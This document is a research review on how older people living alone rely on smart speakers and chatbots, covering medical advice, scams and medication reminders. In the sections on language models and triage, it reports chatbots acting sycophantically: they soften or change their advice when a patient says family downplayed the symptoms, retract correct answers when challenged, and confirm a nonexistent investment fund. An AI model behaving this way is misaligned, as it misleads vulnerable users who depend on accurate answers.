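Living alone often makes checking harder, because there is nobody else at home to ask. If the woman also has poor sight, she may have to find the hospital's number, ring it and wait in a queue. If that effort amounts to six units, leaving the speaker's answer unchecked is reasonable for her. It is still dangerous, because her expected loss from an error is five units, the same as for someone with good sight who didn't check.

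Tiredness probably works in the same way. In the 2025 study of people taking over from automation, participants were 1.4 times less likely to deal with a problem the automation had missed for each point their tiredness rose above its usual level, and 1.75 times less likely for each extra point of workload. An older person who has slept badly may know that she ought to read the letter and still not read it.

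A letter in large print would make it easier for an older person living alone to check what a voice assistant says, and a neighbour who knocks would make an error much less harmful. Telling the person to be more careful does neither. Asking the assistant again is the easiest check but a poor one, because an assistant that has stored the wrong time will normally repeat it.

The rule uses averages, so it treats a hundred small annoyances and one catastrophe as equal if they add up to the same total, though most people would prefer the annoyances. It is also of little use to someone who is already lying on the floor and cannot check anything. For emergencies, the person has to decide beforehand whether to arrange a fallback. Still, people do seem to respond to the stakes roughly as the rule implies. Leidheiser cites a 2008 experiment by Ezer, Fisk and Rogers as evidence that people may depend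 less on an aid when its errors have worse consequences for them.

### Accepting wrong advice

Experiments often use a narrower definition. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines over-reliance as "users accepting incorrect LLM recommendations". This definition is practical because researchers can plant errors and count how many of them participants accept.

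The narrow definition, which counts only the acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, gives odd results outside the laboratory. Suppose a smart speaker answers 100 important questions, 95 of them correctly, and a woman acts on every answer although she could easily have checked. She took the same kind of risk 100 times, but by this definition she over-relied only five times. Another woman rings the clinic to check a wrong answer, and the receptionist mistakenly confirms it. The definition counts this as over-reliance too, although she did everything one could sensibly ask of her. It also leaves out failures in which the assistant gives no advice, such as a reminder that never sounds.

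Liu and colleagues quote a stricter definition of over-reliance, in which the person "would have made a better choice on their own". This added condition is useful when considering people who live alone. If their only alternative to the voice assistant's answer is a guess, accepting the answer may be their best choice, even when it turns out to be wrong.

The researchers looked for signs of over-reliance in what people do while using a language model. They recruited 77 participants from two universities, who used a GPT-4 chatbot on their own computers to rank equipment for surviving in difficult places, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers had inserted plausible falsehoods into the chatbot's answers, and they measured how much these carried over into the finished work. A browser extension recorded every click, scroll, keypress and paste.

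Participants who accepted more of the falsehoods tended to skip the task instructions at the start, copy whole passages and go back to the chatbot repeatedly. Some hesitated over an answer and asked a follow-up question, but accepted the answer anyway. Participants who accepted fewer falsehoods read the task carefully first, edited what they had pasted and worked more independently after verifying an answer.

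Liu and colleagues told participants to use the chatbot and set time limits that they would struggle to meet without it. This made checking harder, so some of the copying may have been a sensible response to time pressure. GPT-4 is also an old model by now, but this matters less than it might seem because the errors came from the researchers, not the model.

Most of these signs have no direct equivalent with a smart speaker, because users can't copy and paste from it, but hesitation does. A woman who doubts an answer may ask an LLM-based assistant "Are you sure?", hear a fluent confirmation and feel that she has checked. Liu and colleagues note that language models can also retract correct answers when a user challenges them, so her question may replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

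Their participants were 22 on average, so the results don't show whether older people accept more wrong advice than younger people. Most experiments on that question used older kinds of automation.

### Do older people over-rely more?

In *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles*, Rovira, McLaughlin and colleagues (2019) summarize earlier research as showing that older adults tend to trust and depend on automation too much, but the experimental results are more mixed.

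Ho, Wheatley and Scialfa (2005) studied reliance in a task close to older people's daily lives. Younger and older participants managed a simulated course of medication with a computer that prompted them with what to take, when and how much, but sometimes omitted a dose or gave the wrong amount. According to Ho, Kiff and colleagues, the older participants trusted the computer more and made more errors as a result. They were more likely to miss a dose when the computer failed to prompt them and to take a wrong dose when it gave the wrong amount. These errors were most common when the computer was highly reliable, but they were also frequent when it was right only 67.5 percent of the time.

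The older participants monitored the computer more than the younger ones did but still made more errors, so inattention does not explain these mistakes. Looking at the advice more often does not help someone who has no other information to compare it with.

An experiment by Vincenzi and Mouloua supports this. Participants in a flight simulation had to track a target and manage fuel while watching an automated monitoring system. Older people noticed fewer of the automation's errors than younger people. But Hardy and colleagues found no age difference when participants did only two of these tasks at once.

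Other work has found older people relying too little. McCarley, Wiegmann and colleagues (2003), in *Effects of Age on Utilization and Perceived Reliability*, asked 45 younger and 45 older adults to look for dangerous items in simulated X-ray images of luggage. Some had an automated aid and some worked alone. The aid flagged 90 of every 100 dangerous bags (a hit rate of 0.90) and 25 of every 100 harmless ones (a false-alarm rate of 0.25).

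McCarley and colleagues measured sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell dangerous bags from harmless ones, regardless of any general tendency to raise the alarm. The aid improved sensitivity only among the younger participants. The aid's own sensitivity was about 1.96, on a scale where 0 is pure guesswork, so any older participant with a lower score would have done better by always following it. McCarley and colleagues conclude that older participants tended to under-use the aid's recommendations. Here again, the two age groups behaved differently even though they held similar opinions, as both judged the aid about equally reliable.

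Perhaps the most revealing measure of checking comes from a simulated farm vehicle. In *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance on an Automated Aid* (Sanchez, 2006), participants steered with the arrow keys while a collision warning system monitored for deer. They could see through the windscreen only while holding down the space bar. Each press counted as a check, and because only one key worked at a time, participants could not steer while they looked.

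Sanchez varied the type and timing of the system's errors. Some participants got false alarms and others got missed deer, with the errors either spread over the whole session or concentrated in one half. People developed different habits depending on the kind of error they met and whether the system was sounding an alarm at the time. Recent errors lowered trust more than old ones. Older adults adjusted to the system's behaviour as younger adults did, but took longer. They were just as willing to use it if it was reliable enough to save them work.

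*Type of automation failure*, a 2004 Georgia Tech thesis, found that false alarms damaged trust more than misses did. Age did not appear to affect trust in that experiment but did affect reliance, and the thesis attributes this to how heavy people felt their workload was.

If the same pattern holds for smart speakers, older owners might eventually learn which functions are unreliable but keep relying on them for longer than younger owners would. This delay matters more for some functions than for others, and relying on a poor weather forecast for a few extra weeks is harmless.

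Researchers disagree about whether older people notice unreliability. Ho, Kiff and colleagues describe a study by Sanford and Maule in which three machines produced 60, 30 and 10 percent of the faults. Younger people learned to look at the worst machine more often, but older people did not. However, in a 2004 experiment by Sanchez, Fisk and Rogers, older people's trust fell when an aid's reliability dropped from 80 to 60 percent, while younger people rated their trust almost the same at both levels.

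Questionnaire results are mixed on whether older adults are more prone to complacency about automation than younger adults. A common questionnaire, the Complacency Potential Rating Scale, measures how far people agree with favourable statements about automation. Leidheiser's older participants scored higher on it than the younger ones, but Rovira and colleagues' older participants scored lower, and Ho, Wheatley and Scialfa found no difference. Despite their higher scores, Leidheiser's older participants behaved no more complacently than the younger ones.

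### The working-memory hypothesis

The leading explanation for over-reliance in older people is the decline with age of working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. Ho, Kiff and colleagues suggest that a person who cannot keep her medication schedule in mind has nothing to compare the computer's instructions with. They also suggest that she is more likely to follow the instructions because that is easier than checking them, which also uses working memory. Leidheiser adds that she may lose track of earlier failures and so think the computer more reliable than it is.

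If the hypothesis is correct, people with a smaller working memory should be more complacent, whatever their age. The gap between younger and older people should also widen as tasks put more strain on memory.

Leidheiser tested these predictions with 40 students and 42 adults with an average age of 70. Participants looked at a map and picked the enemy unit and friendly unit that were closest together, while watching for a call sign in another part of the screen. An aid listed the distances between units. Its more demanding form listed all nine pairs without ranking them by distance, so participants had to search through the numbers. Its easier form showed the three closest pairs, in order. The aid was right on 80 percent of trials, and participants knew it was not perfect.

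The older group scored much lower on working memory, averaging 23 out of 75 against 38 for the students, but the two groups had similar accuracy. With the demanding aid, the students were right on 63 percent of trials when the aid was right and 40 percent when it was wrong, compared with 62 and 39 percent for the older adults. With the easier aid, the students' accuracy fell from 80 to 44 percent when the aid was wrong, and the older adults' fell from 73 to 44 percent. A large drop is a sign of complacency, because it means people went along with the aid's mistakes. The older adults' drop was no larger than the students' with either aid.

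Working memory helped older people do the task. It accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in their accuracy with the demanding aid and 11 percent with the easier one, but it did not predict complacency. Both age groups seemed more complacent with the easier aid, so reducing the strain on memory had not made people check more.

Leidheiser cautions that this does not disprove the hypothesis. The map stayed on the screen throughout, so participants could check the aid against it. The older adults also had 20 seconds for each trial, while the students had 10. Leidheiser doubts that older people traded speed for accuracy, since they usually finished well within the limit. Even so, a generous limit makes checking easier, which could hide an age difference that would appear under time pressure.

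Pak, McLaughlin and colleagues (2016) reached a similar result in *The effect of individual differences in working memory in older adults*. When the automation was correct, older adults with more working memory performed better than those with less. When it was wrong, they all performed poorly regardless of working memory, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that low working memory causes over-reliance. Leidheiser co-wrote the paper, so the two studies are not wholly independent.

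Ho, Kiff and colleagues argue that age differences appear only when people are very busy, which would explain why Vincenzi and Mouloua found one when people had three tasks and Hardy and colleagues found none with two. McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2011) had people do a visual search under time pressure while using an alerting system for a second task. According to Textor (2020), in *The Effects of Increasing Degree of Unreliable Automation on Older Adults’ Performance*, younger and older people performed differently in that experiment, and a heavier workload harmed both groups. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation* suggests that busy people may stop tracking how well the automation is doing and fall back on their earlier opinion of it, which could be why workload matters. Its participants had only one task, so this remains a conjecture.

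Textor then varied the workload directly. Forty-three students and 40 older adults matched taxis with customers on a map, with three of each in the easy version and six in the hard one. The aid either listed all the distances, offered its best three matches or gave a single answer. It was again right 80 percent of the time.

In the easy version, when the aid was right, accuracy rose with the amount of work it did, from 69 percent with the list to 78 percent with three matches and 88 percent with a single answer. When the aid was wrong, accuracy was 73 percent with the list, 75 percent with three matches and 64 percent with a single answer. People who received a single answer therefore gained the most from a correct aid and lost the most from a faulty one. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

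The effect was no stronger in older adults, and it disappeared in the hard version, where it should have been strongest under the workload hypothesis. Textor suspects that the hard version was too difficult. Older participants took about nine seconds over each decision, compared with five or six for the students, and responded to fewer call signs in the second task. They may have kept up on the main task by neglecting the second, which participants in the medication experiment perhaps could not do.

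On balance, these experiments give little support to working memory as a general cause of over-reliance. They fit better with a narrower claim, that some older people rely too much on automation when they are overloaded and cannot easily check its advice against anything else. Even this narrower claim rests mainly on the medication experiment and the flight simulation.

### From the laboratory to the kitchen

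None of these tasks involved talking to a smart speaker, and the differences would not all affect reliance in the same way. In some ways a speaker's answers should be harder to check. Textor's taxis stayed on the screen, but a listener has to remember a spoken answer while she looks for something to compare it with, which could strain working memory more than any of the maps did. A speaker also usually gives one answer, where a phone search would show several, so it resembles the version of Textor's aid that did the most harm when it was wrong.

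In other ways, a kitchen is less demanding than the workload experiments. A woman who wants to know when the transport is coming has no call sign to watch for and no 20-second limit, so she can wait to ask until she has found her glasses. The experiments may apply more to moments when the pan is boiling over and the telephone rings than to an ordinary afternoon.

Errors were also far more common and more visible in the laboratory than they are at home. People soon notice that an aid is unreliable when it is wrong on one trial in five, and Sanchez's simulator showed them the outcome of each decision at once. At home, a user may take a week to notice that a speaker has set the wrong day for a bin collection, and might never discover that its answer about a pension was wrong. Leidheiser and Textor also warned participants that the aid was imperfect, which few people hear from the relative who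 sets up their speaker.

The targeting task did not penalise mistakes either, and Leidheiser thinks this made people more complacent than they would be with real systems. An older person who has missed a hospital appointment, for example, might check the next one several times.

The kind of product also makes a difference. Pak et al. (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, warn that results from earlier research on automation may not apply to consumer technology. Rovira and colleagues report that in one comparison of four areas, older adults trusted automation most in transport, ahead of health and the other two areas. A person may therefore follow a satnav's wrong directions but still check a voice assistant's health advice with a pharmacist.

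Laboratory tasks are still the best way to find out whether people catch errors, because the researcher knows which answers are wrong, while most interviewers in home studies do not. But the experiments compare age groups, not living arrangements. Participants worked online or at computers with a researcher nearby, so the results do not show how they behave when they are alone with a smart speaker for months.

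Users in Honeywell's trial checked the system several times a day when it was new, and most still looked at its reports daily after several months, although nobody required them to. This is limited evidence about voice assistants, because the trial covered only 11 homes and tested a different kind of system. The system also gave users a report to look at, whereas owners of an ordinary speaker see one only if they open the app.

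## Relying on spoken answers about health and money

A smart speaker usually gives a single answer and says it once. If a woman searches on her phone to find out whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets, she can see that one result is from a hospital and another from a shop, notice that they disagree, and reread a sentence. If she asks a speaker, she may not learn where the answer came from or that other sources contradict it. *Responses of Conversational Agents to Health and Lifestyle Prompts* links people's unrealistic expectations of voice assistants to their inability to see how these systems work.

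Speech synthesis reads a false answer as smoothly as a true one, so listeners miss the warning they might get from an unsure pharmacist, who may hesitate or look something up. Fluent wording can mislead even without a voice. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants judged AI answers of low accuracy to be about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers.

### Medical questions to Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant

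In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues (2018) tested what could happen if people acted on a command-based assistant's answers. They gave 54 people medical problems to solve with Siri on a tablet, Alexa on an Echo Dot and Google Assistant on a Home Mini. One problem was what to take for a headache if you have asthma and a nut allergy and are on a blood thinner. After reading the problem and handing back the description, participants had five minutes to question the assistant in their own words. They then said what they would do, and a doctor and a pharmacist rated the worst harm that could result.

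Participants gave up or ran out of time without choosing an action in 226 of the 394 tasks (57 percent). Of the 168 actions they chose, 49 (29 percent) could have caused harm, including 27 (16 percent) that could have caused death. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* later cited the 29 and 16 percent figures as shares of all queries, which overstates the risk. As shares of all tasks, the figures are 12 and 7 percent.

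| Assistant | Tasks | No action chosen | Potentially harmful actions | Of which potentially fatal | Harmful share of chosen actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siri | 129 | 29 | 27 | 18 | 27% |
| Google Assistant | 129 | 72 | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| Alexa | 136 | 125 | 2 | 2 | 18% |

Alexa led to the fewest harmful actions, mainly because it rarely gave people anything to act on. Participants trusted Siri most, with a median of 6 out of 7, against 4 for Google Assistant and 1 for Alexa. Siri showed its transcript of their question and usually a list of web pages, and one participant liked that it "directed me to websites that I could pick from". A speaker has neither feature, but having them did not clearly make people safer. When participants chose an action, it was somewhat less likely to be harmful with Siri than with Google Assistant, but more likely to be potentially fatal. The numbers are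 too small to conclude much from either difference.

Many of the failures were strange. One participant told Siri about taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, for back pain and asked how many drinks were safe that night. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the participant concluded that drinking was fine until then. Google Assistant answered a question about hangovers with a passage from Planned Parenthood's website about cramps and misoprostol, a drug used in abortions. When another participant described a man who had clutched his chest and fallen, Siri misheard. The participant then asked a simpler question about a man falling, without mentioning his chest, and got first aid advice for a fall.

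Bickmore and colleagues analysed 44 of the harmful cases and blamed the assistant alone in 13, the participant alone in 20 and both in the rest. In the most common pattern, seen in nine cases, the participant left out a detail and the assistant correctly answered the incomplete question. An assistant can therefore be accurate and still give dangerous advice, for example when the user does not mention taking a blood thinner.

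The researchers deliberately set problems that were too hard for the assistants and rated the worst possible outcome, so these percentages do not describe everyday use. Participants had an average age of 42, and nearly all had good health literacy. The study excluded non-native English speakers because the assistants had often misheard them in a pilot.

### What language models have changed

An LLM-based assistant would be much less likely to make an error such as setting an alarm called "chronic back pain". It can answer every part of a long question with several conditions, but its failures are harder to notice. It can invent a plausible answer. It can also accept a mistake in the question and build on it, which researchers call sycophancy. The recent tests below all used typed questions, so they measure the quality of the answers but not how well people understand spoken ones.

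In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 patient-style questions about breathing and lung problems to three chatbots in July 2026. Respiratory doctors judged the answers without knowing which chatbot had given them.

| Chatbot | Acceptable answers | Major safety errors | Emergencies rated too mild |
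|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 88% | 3.3% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81% | 6.0% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 74% | 10.0% | 22% |

A third of the questions described emergencies, a far larger share than people would ask about at home, so the overall error rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. A year earlier, *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) found that between 5 percent (Claude) and 13 percent (GPT-4o and Llama) of answers to 222 questions were unsafe. The two studies used different questions and definitions, so comparing them doesn't show how much chatbots improved in between. In both studies, the risk from any one question is small, but it becomes serious for someone who asks every week and never checks the answers.

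Accurate models do not guarantee good decisions. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to use one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home. Participants read about a patient, decided what care was needed and named the conditions they had in mind. The models named a relevant condition in 95 percent of cases when working alone, but people using them did so in less than 35 percent. Participants without a chatbot, most of whom used search engines or trusted websites such as the National Health Service's, had 1.76 times the odds of naming one that chatbot users had. All the groups chose the right level of care about equally often, and most of their choices were wrong.

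As in 2018, part of the reason was that people left out important details. This happened in the participant's first message in 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues examined closely. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The models, including GPT-4o, date from 2024, and newer ones give better answers. But people still have to decide what to mention, and someone talking to a smart speaker without notes may well mention less than someone typing.

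Better design can help with this. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared three chatbots offered to 5,960 American adults through Google's health app. One had minimal instructions, and the other two took people through set steps to prepare for an appointment. People who used the structured versions were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. They were surveyed straight after the conversation, so the results cannot show whether their appointments went better. Preparing for an appointment is also a fairly safe use of AI, because a clinician will hear what the person has prepared.

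### How often do chatbots miss an emergency?

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, gave advice that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52 percent). Those responses covered only two illnesses, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the errors. In a separate check on four classic emergencies, including stroke, the service made no such errors in 128 responses.

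Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same emergency cases to six other models. The models' advice was not urgent enough in 17 percent of responses when they had to pick one of four letters, as in the original test, and in 50 percent when they answered patient-style messages freely. Every free answer counted as an error told the patient to see someone the same day instead of going to an emergency department at once. Of all the free answers, 60 percent made more urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or report.

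Voice assistants speak in sentences, so free-form answers are a better guide than single-letter ones to what an older person would hear. Advice such as "see a doctor today, but go to hospital if your breathing gets worse" may be reasonable for someone whose husband can watch her, but a woman living alone has to remember what to look for and judge her own breathing while she is ill.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested for something close to sycophancy by having the patient mention, in some versions of each case, that family or friends had played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, this raised the share of responses with changed advice from 3 to 13 percent. Nearly all the changed advice was still medically acceptable, and only about half of all the shifts were towards less urgent care. Even so, if a man tells his assistant "my son says it's only indigestion", the answer may partly reflect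 his son's opinion.

### Does a warm tone stop people checking?

In the storyboard experiment with Robin, an agreeable assistant earned more trust than a disagreeable one. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested whether a chatbot's warmth also affects how much people check its answers. They had 199 adults answer six general-knowledge questions with an on-screen chatbot, which gave each person three correct and three wrong answers. Some used a neutral chatbot and the others a warm one that began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Everyone could search the web with one click or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

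Warmth made no detectable difference to whether people checked. But when the chatbot was wrong, participants' odds of choosing its answer were about twice as high with the warm version. Yazan and colleagues stress this result because the effect when the chatbot was right fell just short of statistical significance. The two effects were almost the same size, though, so warmth may have made people more likely to side with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong.

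Whether participants checked the chatbot's answers depended much more on the person. Eighty-two opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none, and those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. Participants who opened more ordinary websites did not give better answers, perhaps because they stopped at the first page that agreed with the chatbot.

Participants were aged 19 to 78, with an average age of 46, but Yazan and colleagues do not report older participants' results separately. Older participants tended to know fewer terms such as "hallucination", and people who knew fewer of these terms did worse when the chatbot was wrong. This is only weak evidence that older people might be more at risk. All participants also had a search button beside the answer, whereas a person who wants to check a smart speaker's answer has to get up and find another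 source.

### Caution among older people

Many older people are already wary of using AI assistants for health questions. *Navigating Privacy and Trust* (Larubbio, Grba and Freed, 2025) cites interviews by Harrington and Egede in which older adults said that people should use AI assistants only for low-risk health questions. *Conversational Agents for Older Adults' Health* (An, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers and found that older people mostly had low acceptance of such systems for health, and that their concerns included the quality of information. *Unveiling the Potential of Large Language Models in Transforming Chronic Disease Management* reports that patients, not specifically older ones, worried that chatbots' answers were out of date.

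Much of this caution seems justified. Xiao and colleagues reached nearly the same conclusion as Harrington and Egede's interviewees: chatbots may suit some low-risk educational questions but should not be used alone to decide what to do in an emergency or whether to change medication. Worrying about old information is also reasonable when an assistant does not give the source or date of its information.

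Caution about spoken answers becomes under-reliance when it stops someone from using help that is good enough. A man who won't ask a voice assistant what "hypertension" means gives up an easy explanation for almost no gain in safety. If he lives alone and thinks the question is too trivial for his doctor, he may never ask anyone. Official tools also make mistakes. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (Brown, 2025) reports a very small test in which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised all five simulated emergencies, while the British health service's online symptom checker missed one.

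Reluctance can also come from concerns other than accuracy. An and colleagues found that older people worried about privacy and about losing their independence. Someone who doesn't ask about her bladder because she doesn't want Amazon to know is not misjudging how good the answer would be.

### Money and scams

Spoken answers about money may be wrong because a fraudster has planted false information. He can, for example, publish a web page that gives his own phone number as a bank's helpline. A customer reading search results on a screen might notice the odd web address or see a different number on the bank's own site. If a smart speaker takes its answer from the fraudulent page, she hears only the number, and she may not hear even that if the assistant places the call. The usual advice to distrust unexpected callers does not protect her, because she initiated the call.

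A language model can also make a scam more convincing without anyone tampering with its sources. Suppose a caller tells a man that his bank needs him to move his savings to a "safe account", and the man asks his assistant how to make a large transfer. The assistant may explain the steps correctly, because nothing in the question suggests fraud. He would do better to ask whether banks ever make such requests. Fraudsters can use the same models to write polite, fluent messages to older people, so good spelling is no longer a sign that a message is genuine.

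Chatbots can accept a false claim contained in a question about money. Yazan and colleagues asked chatbots which global investment firm had recently committed to a $5 billion fund for India. No firm had, but the chatbots usually gave a wrong answer, and the one used in the experiment named BlackRock, a real and very large investment company. An older person who had just heard a salesman describe such a fund could easily take that answer as confirmation. Yazan and colleagues also cite a study by Takayanagi and colleagues in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse.

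These findings are about bad information and bad advice, not fraud against people with smart speakers. They still support the simple precaution of ringing a bank on the number on the back of the card, never on one an assistant has found.

### May I take two tablets tonight?

Suppose a woman who lives alone finds at nine in the evening that her morning blood pressure tablet is still in her pill organiser. She asks her smart speaker, "I missed my tablet this morning, can I take two tonight?"

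A command-based assistant may have no answer, in which case she at least has to ask elsewhere. It may also read out advice about another medicine, such as missed contraceptive pills, where the advice can be to take two in one day. An LLM-based assistant will probably understand her and tell her not to double the dose, which is the usual advice for blood pressure tablets. But she has not said which tablet she takes, how strong it is or when the next one is due, and the way she phrased the question makes a yes more likely. The assistant could still be wrong, and it would sound just as calm as when it is right.

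She should take nothing extra until she has checked. She can read the medicine's name from the box and ask the assistant what the leaflet says about a missed dose, without suggesting an answer. She can also ask it to repeat the name, in case it misheard. Then she should read the section on forgotten doses in the leaflet itself. This is worthwhile under the checking rule because it takes two minutes, and a double dose could make her faint with nobody there to help.

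If the print is too small or the leaflet doesn't answer her question, she should ring a pharmacist or an out-of-hours health line. If she has already taken both tablets, she should ring straight away, without asking the speaker first. She can use the speaker to make the call, as long as she reads out the pharmacy's number from the label.

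## Reminders and daily routines

A woman may know that she takes a blood pressure tablet every morning and still find that day's tablet in the organiser at nine in the evening because she forgot to take it. Psychologists use the term prospective memory for remembering to carry out an intention at the right moment, usually while busy with something else. Remembering a fact is easier in one respect, because a question normally prompts it. If she lives alone, nobody at home asks whether she has taken her tablet, so she has to notice for herself that it is time.

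With a spoken reminder, people don't have to keep track of when to take their medicines. This helps because forgetting is one of the most common reasons people miss medicines unintentionally, according to Corbett, Combs and colleagues (2021) in *Medication Adherence Reminder System for Virtual Home Assistants*. Reminders matter more for people with mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking that falls short of dementia. *Developing a mobile health medication self-management system* cites a study in which 49 percent of people with this impairment reported difficulty remembering to take their medicines. But a reminder does little for someone who skips a tablet on purpose because it makes her dizzy.

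### Between the reminder and the tablet

A medication reminder works only if someone sets it correctly and the device is running at the right time. The older adult then has to hear it, understand which medicine it refers to, take that medicine, and not repeat the dose.

Errors in setting a reminder are easy to miss. Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues (2025) report in *It feels like hard work trying to talk to it* that one carer asked a Google speaker to give a medication reminder an hour later every day, but the change lasted only one day. *Voice Assistants for Health Self-Management* (2024) describes an LLM-based assistant, designed with older people, that helps create reminders from the doctor's written summary of a visit. This should save people from copying out instructions, though somebody still needs to check the reminders against the label on the medicine box.

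If the power or the router then fails, someone waiting for the reminder gets no sign that anything is missing.

The layout of the home can also make a reminder fail. In *A Collaborative Approach to Support Medication Management in Older Adults*, Mathur, Dhodapkar and colleagues (2022) worked with Americans with mild cognitive impairment and their carers, mostly their spouses. These couples usually kept the smart display in the kitchen and the medicines in the bathroom. A woman in the shower would not hear the speaker, and one who heard it over breakfast might forget before reaching the bathroom. Some participants had set so many alarms that they could not remember what each was for. Naming the medicine in the reminder solves this if the speaker repeats the name.

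Taking a dose twice can be worse than missing it. One participant described taking his medicine when a phone alarm rang, then learning from his wife that he had already taken it. He might never have found out if he had lived alone.

A spoken reminder does not show that anyone took the tablet. The speaker records only that it gave the reminder and perhaps that a voice answered "OK". Carers can easily infer more than that. In *Digital Assistive Technology Acceptance and Use by Caregivers of Older Adults*, a carer who had set daily voice reminders said this was much better than having to watch over Grandpa all the time. A wife in the American study liked getting an alert on her phone as confirmation that her husband had taken his medicines. According to the researchers' description, however, the system sent the alert whenever the display began asking him about them.

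Participants in *Caregiver Expectations of Interfacing With Voice Assistants to Support Complex Home Care* wanted a spoken reminder and a way of "seeing if it has been done". A smart dispenser comes closer to this. In *An In-Home Medication Dispensing System to Support Medication Adherence*, Patel, Ivo and colleagues (2022) studied one that alerts people to take their medicines and tracks their use in real time, although a dispenser cannot detect whether someone has swallowed a tablet. Three dispensers on sale in America cost on average more than $300 a year, before set-up charges, according to Mathur, Dhodapkar and colleagues. A plastic pill organiser costs very little and needs no internet connection.

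### What a small failure rate adds up to

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a woman takes two doses a day and 2 percent of her reminders fail. If nothing else prompts her, she misses about 15 of her 730 doses a year. If she also uses a pill organiser, and it lets her catch nine in ten of those in time, she misses one or two.

The pill organiser helps only if she looks at it soon enough. If she finds Tuesday's morning tablet on Tuesday evening, it may be too late to take it safely. The yearly total also doesn't show whether the missed doses are spread out or consecutive. Fifteen missed doses scattered over a year may do little harm with many medicines, but if the router stayed off for a week, she would miss 14 doses in a row.

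Whether the reminder helps depends on how many doses she would forget without it. If she would forget 10 percent, or 73 a year, she would do far better by relying completely on a reminder that fails 2 percent of the time. If she would forget only 1 percent, or about seven doses, she would do worse by relying on the speaker instead of her own habits. She would do best to keep both her habits and the reminder. If she had a 10 percent chance of forgetting whenever the reminder failed, she would miss only one or two doses a year, as with the organiser.

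This arithmetic assumes that she takes the tablet every time the reminder sounds. The few studies on this suggest that people don't always do so.

### Pain medicines and a bottle cap

In *Voice Assistant Reminders for Pain Self-Management Tasks in Aging Adults* (Shade, Rector and colleagues, 2020), 15 people with chronic pain, aged 65 on average, used Google Assistant for four weeks. They set one reminder to take their pain medicine and another to write in a pain diary. Setting up a profile took a median of five minutes, with two requests for help. Participants rated the assistant's usability at 78 out of 100 and found the reminders consistent and helpful for accountability. *You Have One Reminder* (Shade, Rector and colleagues, 2020) reports that three participants set extra reminders for exercise or for activities to take their minds off the pain. *Hey Google, Remind Me to Write in My Diary*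 (Shade, Soumana Hama and colleagues, 2020) reports that participants filled in most of the diary but sometimes left questions blank.

These results show that people could set the reminders and liked them. To check whether they took their medicine, the researchers picked five of the 15 at random (all five were women) and gave each a pill bottle with an electronic cap that recorded when it was opened. Shade, Rector and Kupzyk (2021) report in *Voice Assistant Reminders and the Latency of Scheduled Medication Use* that, by this measure, the women took between 82 and 100 percent of their doses. They opened the bottle within five minutes of 25 of the 168 reminders, and within half an hour of 107 (64 percent). One woman's average gap between reminder and opening was four and a half hours.

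Some participants opened the bottle before the reminder, and the averages count early openings the same as late ones. A woman who opens the bottle at ten to nine for a nine o'clock reminder is following her own routine, or perhaps responding to pain. The woman with the longest gap had strong concerns about pain medicines, so she may have been reluctant rather than forgetful. The researchers also had participants put mints in their old medicine bottles as a reminder to use the new one, a second prompt that most smart speaker owners don't have.

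The electronic cap gives better evidence than asking people, but it records only that the bottle was opened, not whether the tablet was swallowed. With five women and no comparison group, the study cannot show whether the reminders made any difference.

A later trial, *Interactive Voice Assistant Routines* (Shade, Yan and colleagues, 2023), recruited only people who lived alone. The 37 participants, aged 60 and over with chronic pain, used either a standard or an enhanced set of voice routines for 12 weeks. They started the morning routine more often than the evening one. The enhanced group started an average of 50 morning routines and the standard group 16, but the results varied so much that the difference was statistically significant only on a one-sided test. Average pain fell slightly, from 3.60 to 3.19, with no difference between the groups.

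Participants had to start these routines themselves. A routine can organise a morning, but the person must still remember to begin it, which is the hardest part of prospective memory. The trial also did not report whether anyone missed fewer doses of their medicines.

### Reminders for people with mild cognitive impairment

A reminder that says "take your medicine" is risky for someone who may have taken it already. Mathur, Dhodapkar and colleagues therefore built a program for Google's smart display that asked "Have you taken it yet?" If the person said no, it offered to ask again later. If the person could not remember, it suggested checking the pill organiser and waited for an answer.

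Seven people with mild cognitive impairment, each paired with a carer, tried the program at home. In the first four weeks, the pairs answered 84 of 476 questions (18 percent). The researchers then shortened the applause that followed a "yes", allowed more time to reply and added buttons on the screen. Over the next 16 weeks, the five remaining pairs answered 760 of 1,120 questions (68 percent). Part of this rise came from losing two pairs who had hardly used the program, since the other five had answered 27 percent at the start.

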